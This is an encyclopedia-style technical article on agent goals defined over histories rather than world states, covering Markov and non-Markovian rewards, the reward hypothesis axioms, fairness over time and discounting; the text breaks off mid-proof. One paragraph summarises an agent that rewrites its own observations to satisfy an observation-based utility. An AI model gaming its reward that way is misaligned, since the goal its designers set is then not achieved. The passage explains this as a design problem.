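# Agent goals defined over whole histories instead of world states

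## What it means for a goal to depend on history

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, a designer gives an agent a goal by assigning a value to each possible outcome. The outcome is often a state of the world, such as a clean floor or a bank balance at the end of the year, but it can also be a history, the full sequence of what the agent did and observed. A history-based goal can give different values to two histories that end in the same state. Many ordinary instructions have this form. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (Rens, Raskin and colleagues, 2020) gives the examples of an emergency shutdown of a nuclear power plant, where operators must follow a specific sequence to avoid a disaster, and legal procedures in which people must submit documents in a particular order, which can't be inferred from the final set of documents alone.

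The standard mathematics of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn from numerical rewards, scores each step on its own. Handling goals that depend on the past requires extending this mathematics, which takes more memory, data and computing time.

### Agents, environments and rewards

The agent is whatever makes the choices, such as a robot's control program, and the environment is everything it interacts with. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action, and the environment then updates. A state describes the environment at one step; in the simplest models, the agent observes it completely. A policy is a rule for picking actions, based either on the current state alone or on the whole history so far.

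A Markov decision process (MDP) consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward function and, for every state s and action a, the probability Pr(s, a, s′) that s′ comes next. "Markov" names a restriction: these probabilities depend on the current state and action and on nothing earlier. The usual reward function obeys the same restriction. It gives a number R(s, a, s′) for the latest transition, and such a reward is a Markov reward. The return of a history adds these numbers up:

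G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% as much as an immediate one. Because outcomes are partly random, the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

An agent in a finite MDP with a discount factor below 1 needs no memory, because some policy that depends only on the current state does at least as well as every policy that depends on the entire past. Most of the efficient algorithms in the field rely on this.

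### A robot that brings coffee

*Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (Gaon and Brafman, 2020) gives a simple case in which the assumptions fail. A robot earns a reward for bringing coffee only if the user asked for it earlier and has not yet received it. In a version small enough to calculate with, the robot hears either a request or silence at each step, and then it either serves or waits. Requests arrive at random, whatever the robot does. Coffee takes a step to brew, so serving in the same step as a request earns nothing, and one cup fulfills all the requests so far. A cup that meets an open request earns 1 point, and making any cup subtracts 0.2 points.

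Let the state be what the robot hears at the moment. Now compare two histories:

- request, wait, silence, serve
- silence, wait, silence, serve

The robot should earn the point in the first history but not in the second. The latest step is the same in both (s is silence, a is serve, and s′ is whatever the user says next), so any function R(s, a, s′) gives both the same reward. A reward that separates them must depend on earlier steps, which makes it non-Markovian.

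A robot that ignores this problem and goes only by what it hears must treat all silent steps alike. Suppose requests come in 10% of steps. If the robot serves in every silent step, it finds an open order one time in ten and earns 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1 points per silent step, so it does better never to serve. If requests come in 30% of steps, it earns 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 points per silent step, so it does better to serve in all of them than in none, although seven cups in ten go to waste. Gaon and Brafman describe both outcomes. The agent may learn never to make coffee or always to make it, regardless of the requests, depending on how often users ask and how large the penalty for making coffee is.

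Randomness helps a robot without memory a little. With requests in 10% of steps, its best rule is to serve in about one in seven silent steps, chosen at random, which scores roughly 0.034 points per silent step. A robot with one bit of memory, which records whether an order is open, scores 0.08.

### Four kinds of goal

Goals differ in how much of the history they take into account. From the least general to the most general:

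1. A final-state goal gives a history the value U(s) of its last state s. "Coffee on the desk at five o'clock" is a goal of this kind. It makes no difference when the coffee arrived or whether anyone wanted it.
2. A Markov return is the discounted sum G above. One point for every cup, wanted or unwanted, fits this form. So does any final-state goal in an episode that ends: set γ = 1 and let the only reward come with the last step.
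3. A finite-memory goal adds a memory with a fixed number of settings. At each step the new setting depends on the old one and the latest transition, and the reward may depend on the setting too. The real coffee goal is here, with two settings. Reward machines are finite-state machines that do this job.
4. A general history-based goal is any function f from histories to real numbers, and a policy is as good as the expected value of f. Suppose the robot should serve exactly as many cups as the user requests, over an episode with no upper limit on its length. The robot then has to keep a count that can grow without bound, and no fixed number of settings is enough.

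Every goal is a finite-memory goal unless histories can be arbitrarily long. For example, a day of exactly 500 steps has finitely many possible histories, so some finite memory is always enough, though it may have to be enormous.

Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, made such comparisons precise. They count one way of writing goals as at least as expressive as another if, in every finite environment, it can produce every ranking of policies that the other can. They determined whether this holds for each of the 289 ordered pairs among 17 ways of writing goals. Reward machines can express whatever Markov rewards can, and functions of the whole history can express whatever reward machines can, because the discounted sum that a reward machine produces is itself a function of the history. However,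 they judge arbitrary functions of histories to be generally intractable to optimise.

Even these functions cannot express every goal. A designer might want a certain history to occur with probability at least one half and not care how much higher the probability is. No f expresses this, since any f that favours the history also favours making it as likely as possible. This is because f assigns a value to each single history, and the policy's score is the average of those values. Subramani and colleagues also compared only policies that act on the current state, a restriction that matters here, as the coffee robot shows. Many, but not all, of their results carry over to policies with memory.

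### Non-Markovian rewards, non-Markovian dynamics and hidden state

The past can matter in ways other than through the reward, and these are easy to confuse. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (Thiébaux, Gretton and colleagues, 2011) defines a decision process with non-Markovian rewards as an MDP except that the reward function takes the whole sequence of states so far. The probabilities of the next state remain Markov. In the coffee robot example, the past affects only what a cup is worth, not what the user says next.

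Dynamics are non-Markovian when what happens next depends on the past as well as the current state. Suppose the coffee machine jams on every fiftieth cup and the state doesn't include a count of cups. Then two situations with the same state can have different futures. *Policy Gradient Methods for Non-Markovian Reinforcement Learning* (Kar, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) allows both dynamics and rewards to depend on history, and uses a chatbot as an illustration. The observation is the user's latest utterance, and a "yes" can't be understood without the earlier conversation. The user's next utterance and satisfaction both depend on everything said before.

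Partial observability means that the agent sees only part of the world's state, even though that state may be Markov. McCallum explains that if two world states look the same to the agent but call for different actions, an agent that relies only on its current percept will fail to act correctly. The observations then look non-Markovian to the agent even though the world is Markovian.

The modeller has some choice in how to classify a problem. One could treat the coffee user's waiting as a fact about the world that the robot fails to perceive, in which case the reward would be Markov and the state hidden. Rens and colleagues list missing features in the state description among the reasons why rewards depend on history. Even then, a difference remains, because Gaon and Brafman point out that ordinary state variables change at random under the agent's actions, while the extra variables that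 a finite-memory reward needs change deterministically with what the agent has observed and done. So a robot that knows the rule can know for certain whether an order is open, but if it cannot see whether the milk has gone off, it can only estimate.

### Whether the history includes the agent's actions

Some definitions of a history include only states or observations, while others also include the agent's actions. Thiébaux and colleagues assign rewards to sequences of states, and Gaon and Brafman assign them to sequences of states and actions. In the coffee example, "request, wait, silence, serve" and "request, wait, silence, wait" contain the same observations and differ only in the robot's last action. A goal defined on observations alone therefore cannot favour the first history unless the designer adds deliveries to what the robot observes.

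Whether a history includes actions as well as observations also affects what an agent has reason to do. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2012) defines a history as a sequence a₁, o₁, …, aₜ, oₜ of actions and observations, and a utility function as one that gives each finite history a number between 0 and 1. He discusses a goal-seeking agent whose utility depends only on the observations. If this agent gets hold of a device that rewrites its observations, it can use the device to reach its goal. Hibbard proposes that the agent instead compute utility from a model of the environment, which it must infer from both its actions and its observations. A forum post, *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, gives an everyday example. What it means to hear someone say you have succeeded in your task depends on what you did just before, and it means little if you have just paid them to say it.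 Recording actions lets the designer write a goal that treats the two cases differently, but it doesn't by itself stop the agent from deceiving itself. The choice also affects whether history-based goals give an agent any general reason to seek power.

### Turning the history into the state

A history-based goal can be made state-based by treating every finite history h as a state. From h, action a leads to the longer history that adds a and the next observation o, with the probability the environment gives to o after h and a. This is an MDP even when the environment's dynamics are non-Markovian, because the current state contains everything earlier that could matter. If the episode lasts T steps, a goal f, even of the most general kind, becomes a final-state goal when the reward is zero until the last step and f(h) on that step.

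The construction cannot handle every goal, even in principle, because the history at any step is finite. If the robot must serve coffee infinitely often, no finite history determines whether it has succeeded, so there is no step at which to reward it for success.

Storing a value for every history becomes impractical much sooner. The coffee robot has two possible observations and two actions, so each step multiplies the number of histories by four. There are about a million histories after ten steps and about 1.1 trillion (4²⁰) after twenty. At eight bytes per history, a table would take up nearly nine terabytes for twenty steps and about nine million terabytes for thirty. If the robot keeps one bit of memory instead of the full history, it has four states (request or silence, order open or not), however long it runs.

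Learning from histories is arguably a bigger problem than storing them. A history only grows, so it never recurs within an episode. A robot that keeps a separate entry for each history can't apply what it learned yesterday to today if a single early step was different. Kar and colleagues conclude that acting on the full history is practically impossible over an indefinite horizon, and have the agent learn a compact summary of it instead.

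The systematic study of this problem began with Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*. They argued that the Markov assumption is especially doubtful for rewards, since people often want to reward behaviour that extends over time. An MDP can encode such rewards if its states contain enough history, but they noted that designers find it hard to build suitable states by hand. In their approach, the designer describes the behaviour in a temporal logic (a formal language with expressions such as "at some time in the past"), and an algorithm constructs an equivalent MDP. The name "decision process with non-Markovian rewards" comes from this work. In *Structured Solution Methods for Non-Markovian Decision Processes*, Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1997) extended the approach to dynamics that depend on history. They also noticed that some of the history may not matter. For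 example, if the robot is rewarded for delivering within five steps of an order, but bad weather makes every attempt too risky, it doesn't need to know when the order came in.

In an example from Thiébaux and colleagues, a process has two states, and a fact p is false in one and true in the other. The agent earns a reward only the first time p becomes true. Although infinitely many histories earn the reward, since the agent may stay in the state where p is false for any number of steps, the equivalent MDP has only four states. Each combines an original state with a summary of what has happened so far, and only one carries a reward. Any policy for this MDP translates into a policy with memory for the original process, with exactly the same value.

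### Language models, where the transcript is the state

Reinforcement learning on language models includes the history in the state. *Hista and Numca* (2026), a paper on training such models, defines the state as the prompt plus all the text so far. Each action picks the next token, a short piece of text, and the transition appends it. There is no discounting, and the reward is zero until the response ends, when it depends on the final state. Because the final state is the entire text, a goal defined on that state can still depend on order. For example, a grader can mark down a proof for using a lemma before proving it.

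There are far more states here than in the coffee robot example. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives typical vocabularies of 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, and even a 32,000-token vocabulary allows about 10⁹⁰ different texts of twenty tokens. Training still works because it doesn't require filling in a table with an entry for every state. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that developers estimate the quantities they need from sampled responses, and that the network applies what it learns from one text to similar ones.

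So the same chatbot is non-Markovian for Kar and colleagues, who take the latest utterance as the observation, and Markovian in these papers, which take the transcript as the state. Both descriptions are valid because whether a goal depends on history is determined by both the goal and the choice of state. The claim that a goal "is not about states" is therefore meaningless until someone specifies which states. How much of the past the goal requires is less a matter of convention. The coffee goal requires one bit, while judging an essay may require the whole transcript.

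A transcript matches the environment's state exactly only when the environment consists entirely of text. A model that runs commands on a computer sees what the commands print, which may not include every file they changed. Its transcript is a history of actions and observations in the ordinary sense, and part of the environment's state is hidden from the model.

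## When a preference over histories can be written as a sum of rewards

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected value of the cumulative sum of a scalar signal, the reward. The fewer things the reward may depend on, the stronger this claim is. The coffee robot's goal is a counterexample if the reward must be Markov and the state is only what the robot hears, but not if the reward may depend on the whole history.

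*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out which goals satisfy the hypothesis. It treats a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories, because an agent in a random world chooses between distributions, not single histories. Each step in a history is an observation and the action that follows it. The preference covers all conceivable histories and does not depend on the environment, which only limits the distributions an agent can bring about. One policy counts as at least as good as another if, from some time onwards, the designer always finds its distribution over the history so far at least as good.

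### The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms

Four of the conditions come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Below, A, B and C are distributions over histories, and pA + (1 − p)C is the lottery that draws from A with probability p and otherwise from C. The sign ≽ means "is at least as good as", and ~ means "is exactly as good as".

Completeness requires that for any histories A and B, either A ≽ B or B ≽ A. A person violates it if they can't rank a history in which a judge acts justly against one in which the judge acts mercifully. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person would prefer the merciful history after a tiny improvement to it, while this person may still be unable to rank the two. Violating completeness in this way doesn't seem irrational, although a machine that has to act will do one or the other.

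Transitivity means that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. Suppose a taxi company compares routes on safety, speed, and energy use, and prefers whichever of two routes is better on at least two of these. From best to worst, the routes rank A, B, C on safety; B, C, A on speed; and C, A, B on energy use. The company then prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. This looks irrational, because the company would pay a little for each swap to a route it prefers and end up back at its original route with less money.

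Independence says that A ≽ B exactly when pA + (1 − p)C ≽ pB + (1 − p)C, for every C and every p strictly between 0 and 1. A courier firm violates this if it wants to deliver as many parcels as possible while keeping its van's expected number of scrapes to at most one a day. Suppose the slow route delivers 4 parcels with no scrapes and the fast route delivers 10 parcels with two scrapes, so the firm prefers the slow route. If there is an even chance that the van won't start, the fast route averages 5 parcels and one scrape, which the limit allows, while the slow route averages only 2 parcels, so the firm now prefers the fast route.

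Bowling and colleagues use a case of this type, called a constrained MDP, and object that what the firm does after the van has started depends on the fact that it might not have started. They find that much harder to defend than a violation of independence in the abstract. The firm could answer that the limit applies to a large fleet, where averages are close to actual counts. But then the outcome it cares about is the fleet's record, and a preference over fleet records can satisfy independence.

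Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. A rule that gives safety absolute priority violates this. Let A be a delivered parcel, B a van that stays in the garage, and C a fatal accident. Any chance of C, however small, makes the lottery worse than B, so no lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B. Such a ranking is coherent, and in 1953 the mathematician Melvin Hausner developed a theory for it that uses utilities with several components. But a firm that followed it could never send out a van, so probably few people who say "safety first" rank histories this way.

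A preference satisfies these four axioms exactly when there is a function u from histories to numbers such that the better distribution is always the one with the higher average u. We can then define the reward for a step t that follows history h as u(h followed by t) − u(h). These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history, apart from a constant, but each one may depend on everything in h.

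### The axiom about time

To get a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Write t·A for the distribution A with step t placed in front of every history. The axiom says that every step t has a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B,

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

So putting the same step in front of two futures may shrink the difference between them, but it can't reverse that difference or scale it by different factors for different pairs. The axiom is stated only in terms of lotteries. With γ(t) = 1, it means that if two histories are equally likely, the designer doesn't care which of them gets the extra step.

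The proof is short. Set the utility of the empty history to zero, and call the utility of a single step its reward, r(t) = u(t). Taking B to be the empty history gives u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h) for every history h. Applying this repeatedly,

u(t₁t₂t₃) = r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃).

This is a sum of Markov rewards with a discount that may vary from step to step. Conversely, any such sum satisfies all five axioms. The preference determines the discount as well as the reward. For example, if a step is worth 1 point and the same step twice in a row is worth 1.9, its discount is 0.9. A discount of 1 everywhere gives total or average reward, and a discount of 0 ends an episode.

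The coffee goal violates only this axiom. With no request outstanding, serving in a silent step scores 0.2 points less than waiting. If the step "request, wait" comes first, serving scores 0.8 points more than waiting. The axiom requires 0.8 = γ × (−0.2), so γ would have to be −4.

This preference doesn't look irrational, so temporal indifference, unlike transitivity, doesn't seem to be a requirement of rationality. It describes goals for which the past doesn't change how the possible futures compare, and a designer with another kind of goal hasn't made a mistake.

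### Koopmans and Pitis

Economists had studied a similar question about consumption. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, Koopmans (1960) showed that a few simple postulates about infinite consumption programs imply impatience for broad classes of them. In *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008) restate the two central axioms. In these axioms, x and y are whole programs; α, β, α′ and β′ are consumption in single periods; and αx is the program consisting of α followed by x.

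- Stationarity: αx ≽ αy exactly when x ≽ y.
- Separability of the first two periods: αβx ≽ α′β′x exactly when αβy ≽ α′β′y.

Together with continuity and some technical conditions, these imply that people rank programs by u(x₁) + ρu(x₂) + ρ²u(x₃) + …, with a single ρ between 0 and 1. Stationarity is close to temporal indifference but doesn't involve lotteries. Separability prevents today's consumption from changing how heavily later periods count, so ρ is the same throughout.

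A taste for variety violates both stationarity and separability. Suppose someone likes pasta slightly more than fish but hates having the same dish two days running. Of the two alternating menus, this person prefers the one that starts with pasta. If today's meal is fixed as pasta and the menus start tomorrow, the preference reverses, which violates stationarity. Whether "pasta, fish" is a better start than "fish, pasta" also depends on what comes on the third day, which violates separability. It would be odd to call this irrational. Bleichrodt and colleagues describe stationarity as the condition most open to empirical challenge, and its violations led to alternatives such as hyperbolic discounting. They also repaired a flaw in Koopmans's original theorem, which imposed the axioms on all programs and so unintentionally forced utility to be bounded.

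Pitis (2019), in *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning*, derived a discount that depends on the state and action. The things compared are prospects, each consisting of a starting state and a policy to follow from there, and Pitis assumes that earlier history makes no difference to how they compare. Three axioms join versions of the von Neumann–Morgenstern ones:

- Irrelevance of unrealisable actions. Two policies that produce the same random process are equally good. An employer breaks this by preferring a guard who would refuse bribes, in a post where nobody will ever offer one. That seems reasonable if the employer values character, or isn't quite sure about the post.
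- Dynamic consistency. The ranking of plans for the time after an action stays the same once the agent has taken the action. Someone who sets an alarm for six, knowing that by morning they will prefer to sleep until nine, breaks it. This looks more like a failure of rationality, since the person predictably undoes their own plans.
- Horizon continuity. Following a policy for n steps and then switching to another gets as close as one likes to the value of never switching, as n grows. The goal of serving coffee infinitely often breaks this. If the second policy never serves, every switch scores 0, however late it comes, while never switching scores 1. The goal may be impractical, but it isn't incoherent.

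From these axioms it follows that the value of taking action a in state s and then following policy Π is

U(s, aΠ) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) × E[U(s′, Π)],

where s′ is the next state and E denotes an average. The factor Γ(s, a) may even exceed 1, provided there is discounting in the long run. Earlier authors had ruled this out because repeating such a step forever could give infinite value. Pitis replies that some endless repetitions can't happen, and that a chess program has no need to value a game in which White plays the same pawn move forever.

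Pitis illustrates the need for a varying discount with an agent that walks along a cliff forever on a high, middle or low path, and can jump down but not climb up. Staying on the high path is worth 50, the middle path 0 and the low path 100. Pitis also assigns values to routes that include jumps. With a fixed discount of 0.9, the only rewards that fit the best routes imply values of −30 for staying high and −20 for staying in the middle, which reverses their order. This happens because, under a fixed discount, the reward for a single step on a path also determines the value of staying there forever. A separate discount for each path lets the two vary independently.

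A fixed discount can still give the right optimal policy. Pitis proves that for any preference that satisfies the axioms and has an optimal policy, and for any discount γ below 1, some Markov reward has the same optimal policy and the same optimal values. But that reward may rank the other policies wrongly, as in the cliff example. This matters because agents in complicated environments rarely find the optimal policy.

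### Tasks that no Markov reward captures

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, start from a given environment and ask which tasks a designer can convey in it. They consider three types of task:

1. A set of acceptable policies, all of which must score higher than every other policy. In the stricter version, the acceptable policies must also tie for the best score.
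2. A partial ordering of policies, for example into great, good and bad ones, with no view about the rest.
3. A partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. This can express "reach the goal safely in under thirty steps, or at least the subgoal in under twenty".

For each type, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. A case with two states is enough. The agent starts on the left, and whatever it does takes it to the other side. It can press button 1 or button 2 at each step, and the task is to use the same button on both sides. Call the rewards for the two buttons x₁ and x₂ on the left, and y₁ and y₂ on the right. A policy that presses button i on the left and button j on the right has the value

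V(i, j) = xᵢ + γyⱼ + γ²xᵢ + γ³yⱼ + … = (xᵢ + γyⱼ) / (1 − γ²).

The policies (1, 1) and (2, 2) should rank above (1, 2) and (2, 1). But V(1, 1) > V(1, 2) requires y₁ > y₂, and V(2, 2) > V(2, 1) requires y₂ > y₁. No rewards satisfy both, whatever the discount. Abel and colleagues use the opposite task, in which the agent must press different buttons. Swapping the button labels on one side turns one task into the other.

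More generally, any policy that is not optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state. It must therefore be possible to get from any acceptable policy to any other by changing the action in one state at a time, with every policy along the way also acceptable. The policies (1, 1) and (2, 2) don't meet this requirement, because they differ in both states and both policies in between are unacceptable. For the same reason, no Markov reward can express "always move in the same direction" on a grid whose state is only the agent's position.

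These failures also occur in randomly generated tasks. Abel and colleagues found an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that constructs a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on random sets of acceptable policies, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also showed that a task may have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them.

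Recording one fact, the last button pressed, makes the button task easy, because the reward can then be 1 point for pressing that button again. Subramani and colleagues confirm that reward machines can express the mirror-image ranking, which Markov rewards cannot express.

### Several objectives, risk and possibility

In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) examine three classes of task that designers might well want, and require the reward to reproduce the ranking of all policies. If the reward only had to make one particular deterministic policy optimal, a Markov reward would always suffice, such as one that gives 1 point whenever the agent does what that policy prescribes.

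The first class has several reward functions and a rule for trading them off. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can replace them only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum, R = w₁R₁ + … + wₖRₖ. For example, a rule might rank policies by their lowest expected score on any of the reward functions. Suppose one action gives Ann a point and the other gives Bob a point. Either action alone has a lowest score of 0, but choosing by coin toss gives each person an expected score of one half, so the toss ranks highest. A weighted sum gives w₁ for Ann's point, w₂ for Bob's, and (w₁ + w₂)/2 for the toss, which is the average of the other two and so can't be higher than both. A single Markov reward also can't replace rules that use strict priorities or thresholds, except in degenerate cases.

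The second class involves risk. A cautious designer may prefer a certain 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. The standard way to model this is to maximise the average of f(G), where G is the return and f is a function that flattens out, such as a logarithm. Skalse and Abate prove that, in general, no Markov reward can express this objective. If the discount is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all conceivable trajectories alike, their returns can differ only by rescaling and shifting, so neither return can be a curved function of the other. A Markov reward can sometimes work when the environment allows only some trajectories, for instance if it branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state. But then the designer has to know the environment in detail, and the reward may give different behaviour elsewhere.

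With memory, rewards can express some attitudes to risk but not all. For a preference based on f(G), the designer can add the running total to the state and give a reward of f(new total) − f(old total) at each step. For a preference that penalises variance, Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1. Always choosing 1 gives an average total of 1.5 with variance 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first number always gives exactly 1. If the penalty is more than 2 points per unit of variance, the second policy is better, and the agent has to remember the first number to follow it. Bowling and colleagues say that a richer state overcomes the problem, which is true for the best policy but not for the complete ranking. A guaranteed total of 0 scores 0 and a guaranteed total of 2 scores 2, but an even lottery between them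 scores 1 minus the penalty. If scores were averages of utilities over histories, the lottery would score 1, so the ranking violates independence however much the agent remembers.

The third class is what Skalse and Abate call modal tasks, which depend on what the agent could have done. One such task requires that the agent always be able to return to its starting state, whether or not it ever does. In any one known environment, an ordinary reward can express this by penalising states the agent can't return from. But no single reward works in every environment, unless the task doesn't really depend on what is possible. Defining the goal over histories doesn't solve this, because a robot that crosses a bridge and never turns back leaves the same history whether or not the bridge was one-way. Modal tasks are useful, for example, when a designer trains a robot in an imperfect simulation and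 wants it to avoid places where an accident is possible, as well as accidents themselves.

### Fairness over time

Fairness is a harder test than the coffee example because people disagree about what it requires and because the necessary memory can keep growing. *Remembering to Be Fair* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2023) begins with two ways to send 80,000 doses of vaccine to countries A and B over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month to A for two months and then 20,000 a month to B. The other sends each country 10,000 every month. Each country ends up with 40,000 doses under both plans, so a goal that depends only on the final totals ranks the plans equally, even though B gets nothing for the first two months under the first plan.

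Alamdari and colleagues split the judgement into parts. A status function uses the history so far to measure how well each person or country is doing, for example by how many doses it has received. An aggregation function turns these figures into a fairness score. The designer also decides when to assess fairness, which could be only at the end, at regular intervals, at every step, or whenever some event occurs, such as the delivery of another million doses. In the vaccine example, unfairness to B can be measured by how far it is below the average of the two countries. Under the first plan, B is 10,000 doses below the average after the first month, 20,000 after the second, 10,000 after the third and none after the fourth. The equal totals at the end don't cancel the earlier shortfalls, which would require B to be ahead for a while. When designers choose how to combine the scores, they have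 to answer the moral question of whether being ahead later makes up for being behind earlier.

Their running example is sharing out doughnuts. Suppose three children always stand at the counter, so the state looks the same every time. A deterministic policy without memory gives every doughnut to the same child. Choosing at random is fair on average, but with 24 doughnuts the chance that each child gets exactly 8 is only about 3.4%. To give the children turns, the server has to know who has already had a doughnut. The goal of sharing fairly violates temporal indifference in the same way as the coffee goal, since putting "Ann got a doughnut" in front of two futures can reverse which is better.

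The memory needed depends on the status function. Alamdari and colleagues prove that a finite memory suffices exactly when the function has finitely many possible values and, for each value, a finite-state machine can recognise the histories that produce it. A record of whose turn it is meets this condition, but an unbounded count of doughnuts doesn't. They also simulated a shop with five customers and 100 doughnuts, where a single episode allows about 97 million possible sets of counts. For each real experience, they also trained their learning method on what would have happened with other counts in memory. It reached fairer allocations than the other learning methods they tried, including a neural network with its own learned memory.

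*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving allocations less weight as they age, which keeps the memory bounded however long the process runs. If a tally shrinks by 10% at each step before the server adds any new doughnut, it can never exceed 10. The drawback is that someone who missed a turn fifty steps ago has almost no claim left, because a doughnut from then counts for about half a percent of a new one. That may be acceptable in a doughnut shop, but much less so on a waiting list for surgery.

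Some views of fairness also conflict with independence. A parent with one doughnut and two children may think that giving it to either child is equally good, but that tossing a coin is better. Independence implies that a lottery between two equally good outcomes is as good as either outcome. If histories include the toss, the parent can keep this preference and satisfy independence by treating "Ann got it after a fair toss" and "Ann simply got it" as different histories.

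### Whether a richer state removes the counterexamples

A defender of the reward hypothesis can reply that the states in these examples left out information the reward depends on. If the state includes the open order, the last button, the running total or the doughnut counts, a Markov reward exists. For preferences that satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms on finite histories, expanding the state always works, because in the worst case the state can be the whole history. Pitis gives a construction that can use fewer states by merging two histories if they end in the same state and the agent's preferences over future policies are the same after both. The result may still have uncountably many states when the environment has only finitely many. Bowling and colleagues let the designer's observations differ from the agent's, so that the designer's observations can include a finite-state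 machine that tracks what the goal requires.

The courier firm's limit on expected scrapes and the absolute priority for safety still conflict with independence and continuity, however much of the history is remembered. Nor does remembering more show whether the bridge was one-way. One could also write the probabilities, or the map of the environment, into the description of each outcome, as the parent did with the coin toss. But if every distinction is allowed, the axioms no longer rule anything out. Even the taxi company's circular ranking becomes transitive if "route A when the alternative was B" and "route A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes. So anyone defending the axioms this way needs an independent reason to think that a distinction matters, which the parent plausibly has for the coin toss and the taxi company lacks.

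Even where adding information to the state lets the goal be written as a sum of rewards, the goal wasn't such a sum over the states needed to describe the environment's dynamics. The designer had to work out the goal first and then choose states to fit it. On this reading, the reward hypothesis adds little to expected utility theory, and the practical question is how small the added state can be.

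The reply also leaves open who keeps the record. If the designer tracks the coffee orders and rewards the robot correctly, the robot receives scalar rewards whose sum expresses the goal. But a robot that can't see or remember the orders can't tell one silent step from another, so it does no better than the memoryless robot that serves at random.

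## How the horizon and the discount decide whether a best policy exists

An agent that never stops produces an infinite history, and its designer has to turn the sequence of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … into a single value. There are several ways to do this, and under some of them no policy is best. Each reward may depend on the whole history up to that step, so what follows covers both Markov and non-Markov rewards.

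### Five ways to value an infinite history

| Method | Value of r₁, r₂, r₃, … | What makes little or no difference |
|---|---|---|
| Finite horizon m | r₁ + … + rₘ | Everything after step m |
| Geometric discounting | r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ below 1 | Distant rewards |
| General summable discounting | d₁r₁ + d₂r₂ + d₃r₃ + …, where the weights have a finite sum | Distant rewards, though the weights may fall more slowly |
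| Limit average | The limit of (r₁ + … + rₘ)/m as m grows | Any finite stretch |
| Undiscounted total | r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + … | When the rewards arrive |

A designer who uses a finite horizon m must choose it in advance. Hutter (2006) objects in *General Discounting versus Average Reward* that people often decide how long to run a system by watching how well it does.

With a discount of 0.99, a reward 1,000 steps away keeps about 0.004% of its weight. Hutter measures foresight by the effective horizon, the number of steps it takes for the total remaining weight to halve. For geometric discounting this is ln 2 / ln(1/γ), or about 69 steps at 0.99 and 14 at 0.95, whatever the agent's age. If the weight of step t is 1/(t(t + 1)) instead, the effective horizon at step t is t, so the agent becomes more farsighted with age. A reward 1,000 steps away has 0.0002% of the weight of an immediate one at step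 1, and 25% at step 1,000.

The limit average has the opposite fault, since it gives a million steps of 0 followed by 1 forever the same value as 1 forever. The limit may also not exist. If rewards come in runs of one 1, two 0s, four 1s, eight 0s and so on, the average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. The undiscounted total works for episodes that end, but over an infinite history it can't distinguish 1 point per step from half a point per step, because both totals are infinite.

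### A task with no best policy

*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives a small task in which every policy can be improved. At each step the agent either waits or acts. Only the first act earns a reward, which is 1 − 1/t at step t, with no discounting. Acting first at step 2 therefore earns 0.5, and acting first at step 100 earns 0.99. Whichever step a policy picks, the next one is better, and never acting earns nothing. Randomising doesn't help, because the expected reward is still below 1, and a policy that always waits until a late enough step earns more.

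A designer could reasonably settle for a policy that acts at step 100, which is within 0.01 of the upper limit. But an agent that decides at each step whether to wait once more will always wait, so it never acts and gets the worst possible result. Hutter reaches the same conclusion by considering finite lifetimes. An agent that lives for m steps does best to act at step m, so as m grows, the best policies approach the policy of never acting.

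Switching to the limit average doesn't solve the problem. Suppose that acting at step t gives a reward of 1 − 1/t at every step from then on. The limit average is then 1 − 1/t, so waiting one more step is still always better. Discounting makes a best policy possible. In the original task with γ = 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie exactly as the best times to act. With γ = 0.9999, steps 100 and 101 tie.

### Continuity and compactness

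The discount makes the utility continuous. A utility is continuous if the largest difference in utility between any two infinite histories that agree for the first n steps shrinks to zero as n grows. Wyeth and Hutter define continuity one history at a time, requiring that the highest and lowest utilities among histories that share its first n steps both approach its own utility as n grows. The two definitions are equivalent when there are finitely many actions and observations.

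The delay task violates this. Waiting forever is worth 0, but for every n, some histories that start with n steps of waiting are worth almost 1.

If the actions and observations are finite in number and the utility is continuous, a best policy exists in every environment. The proof has four steps:

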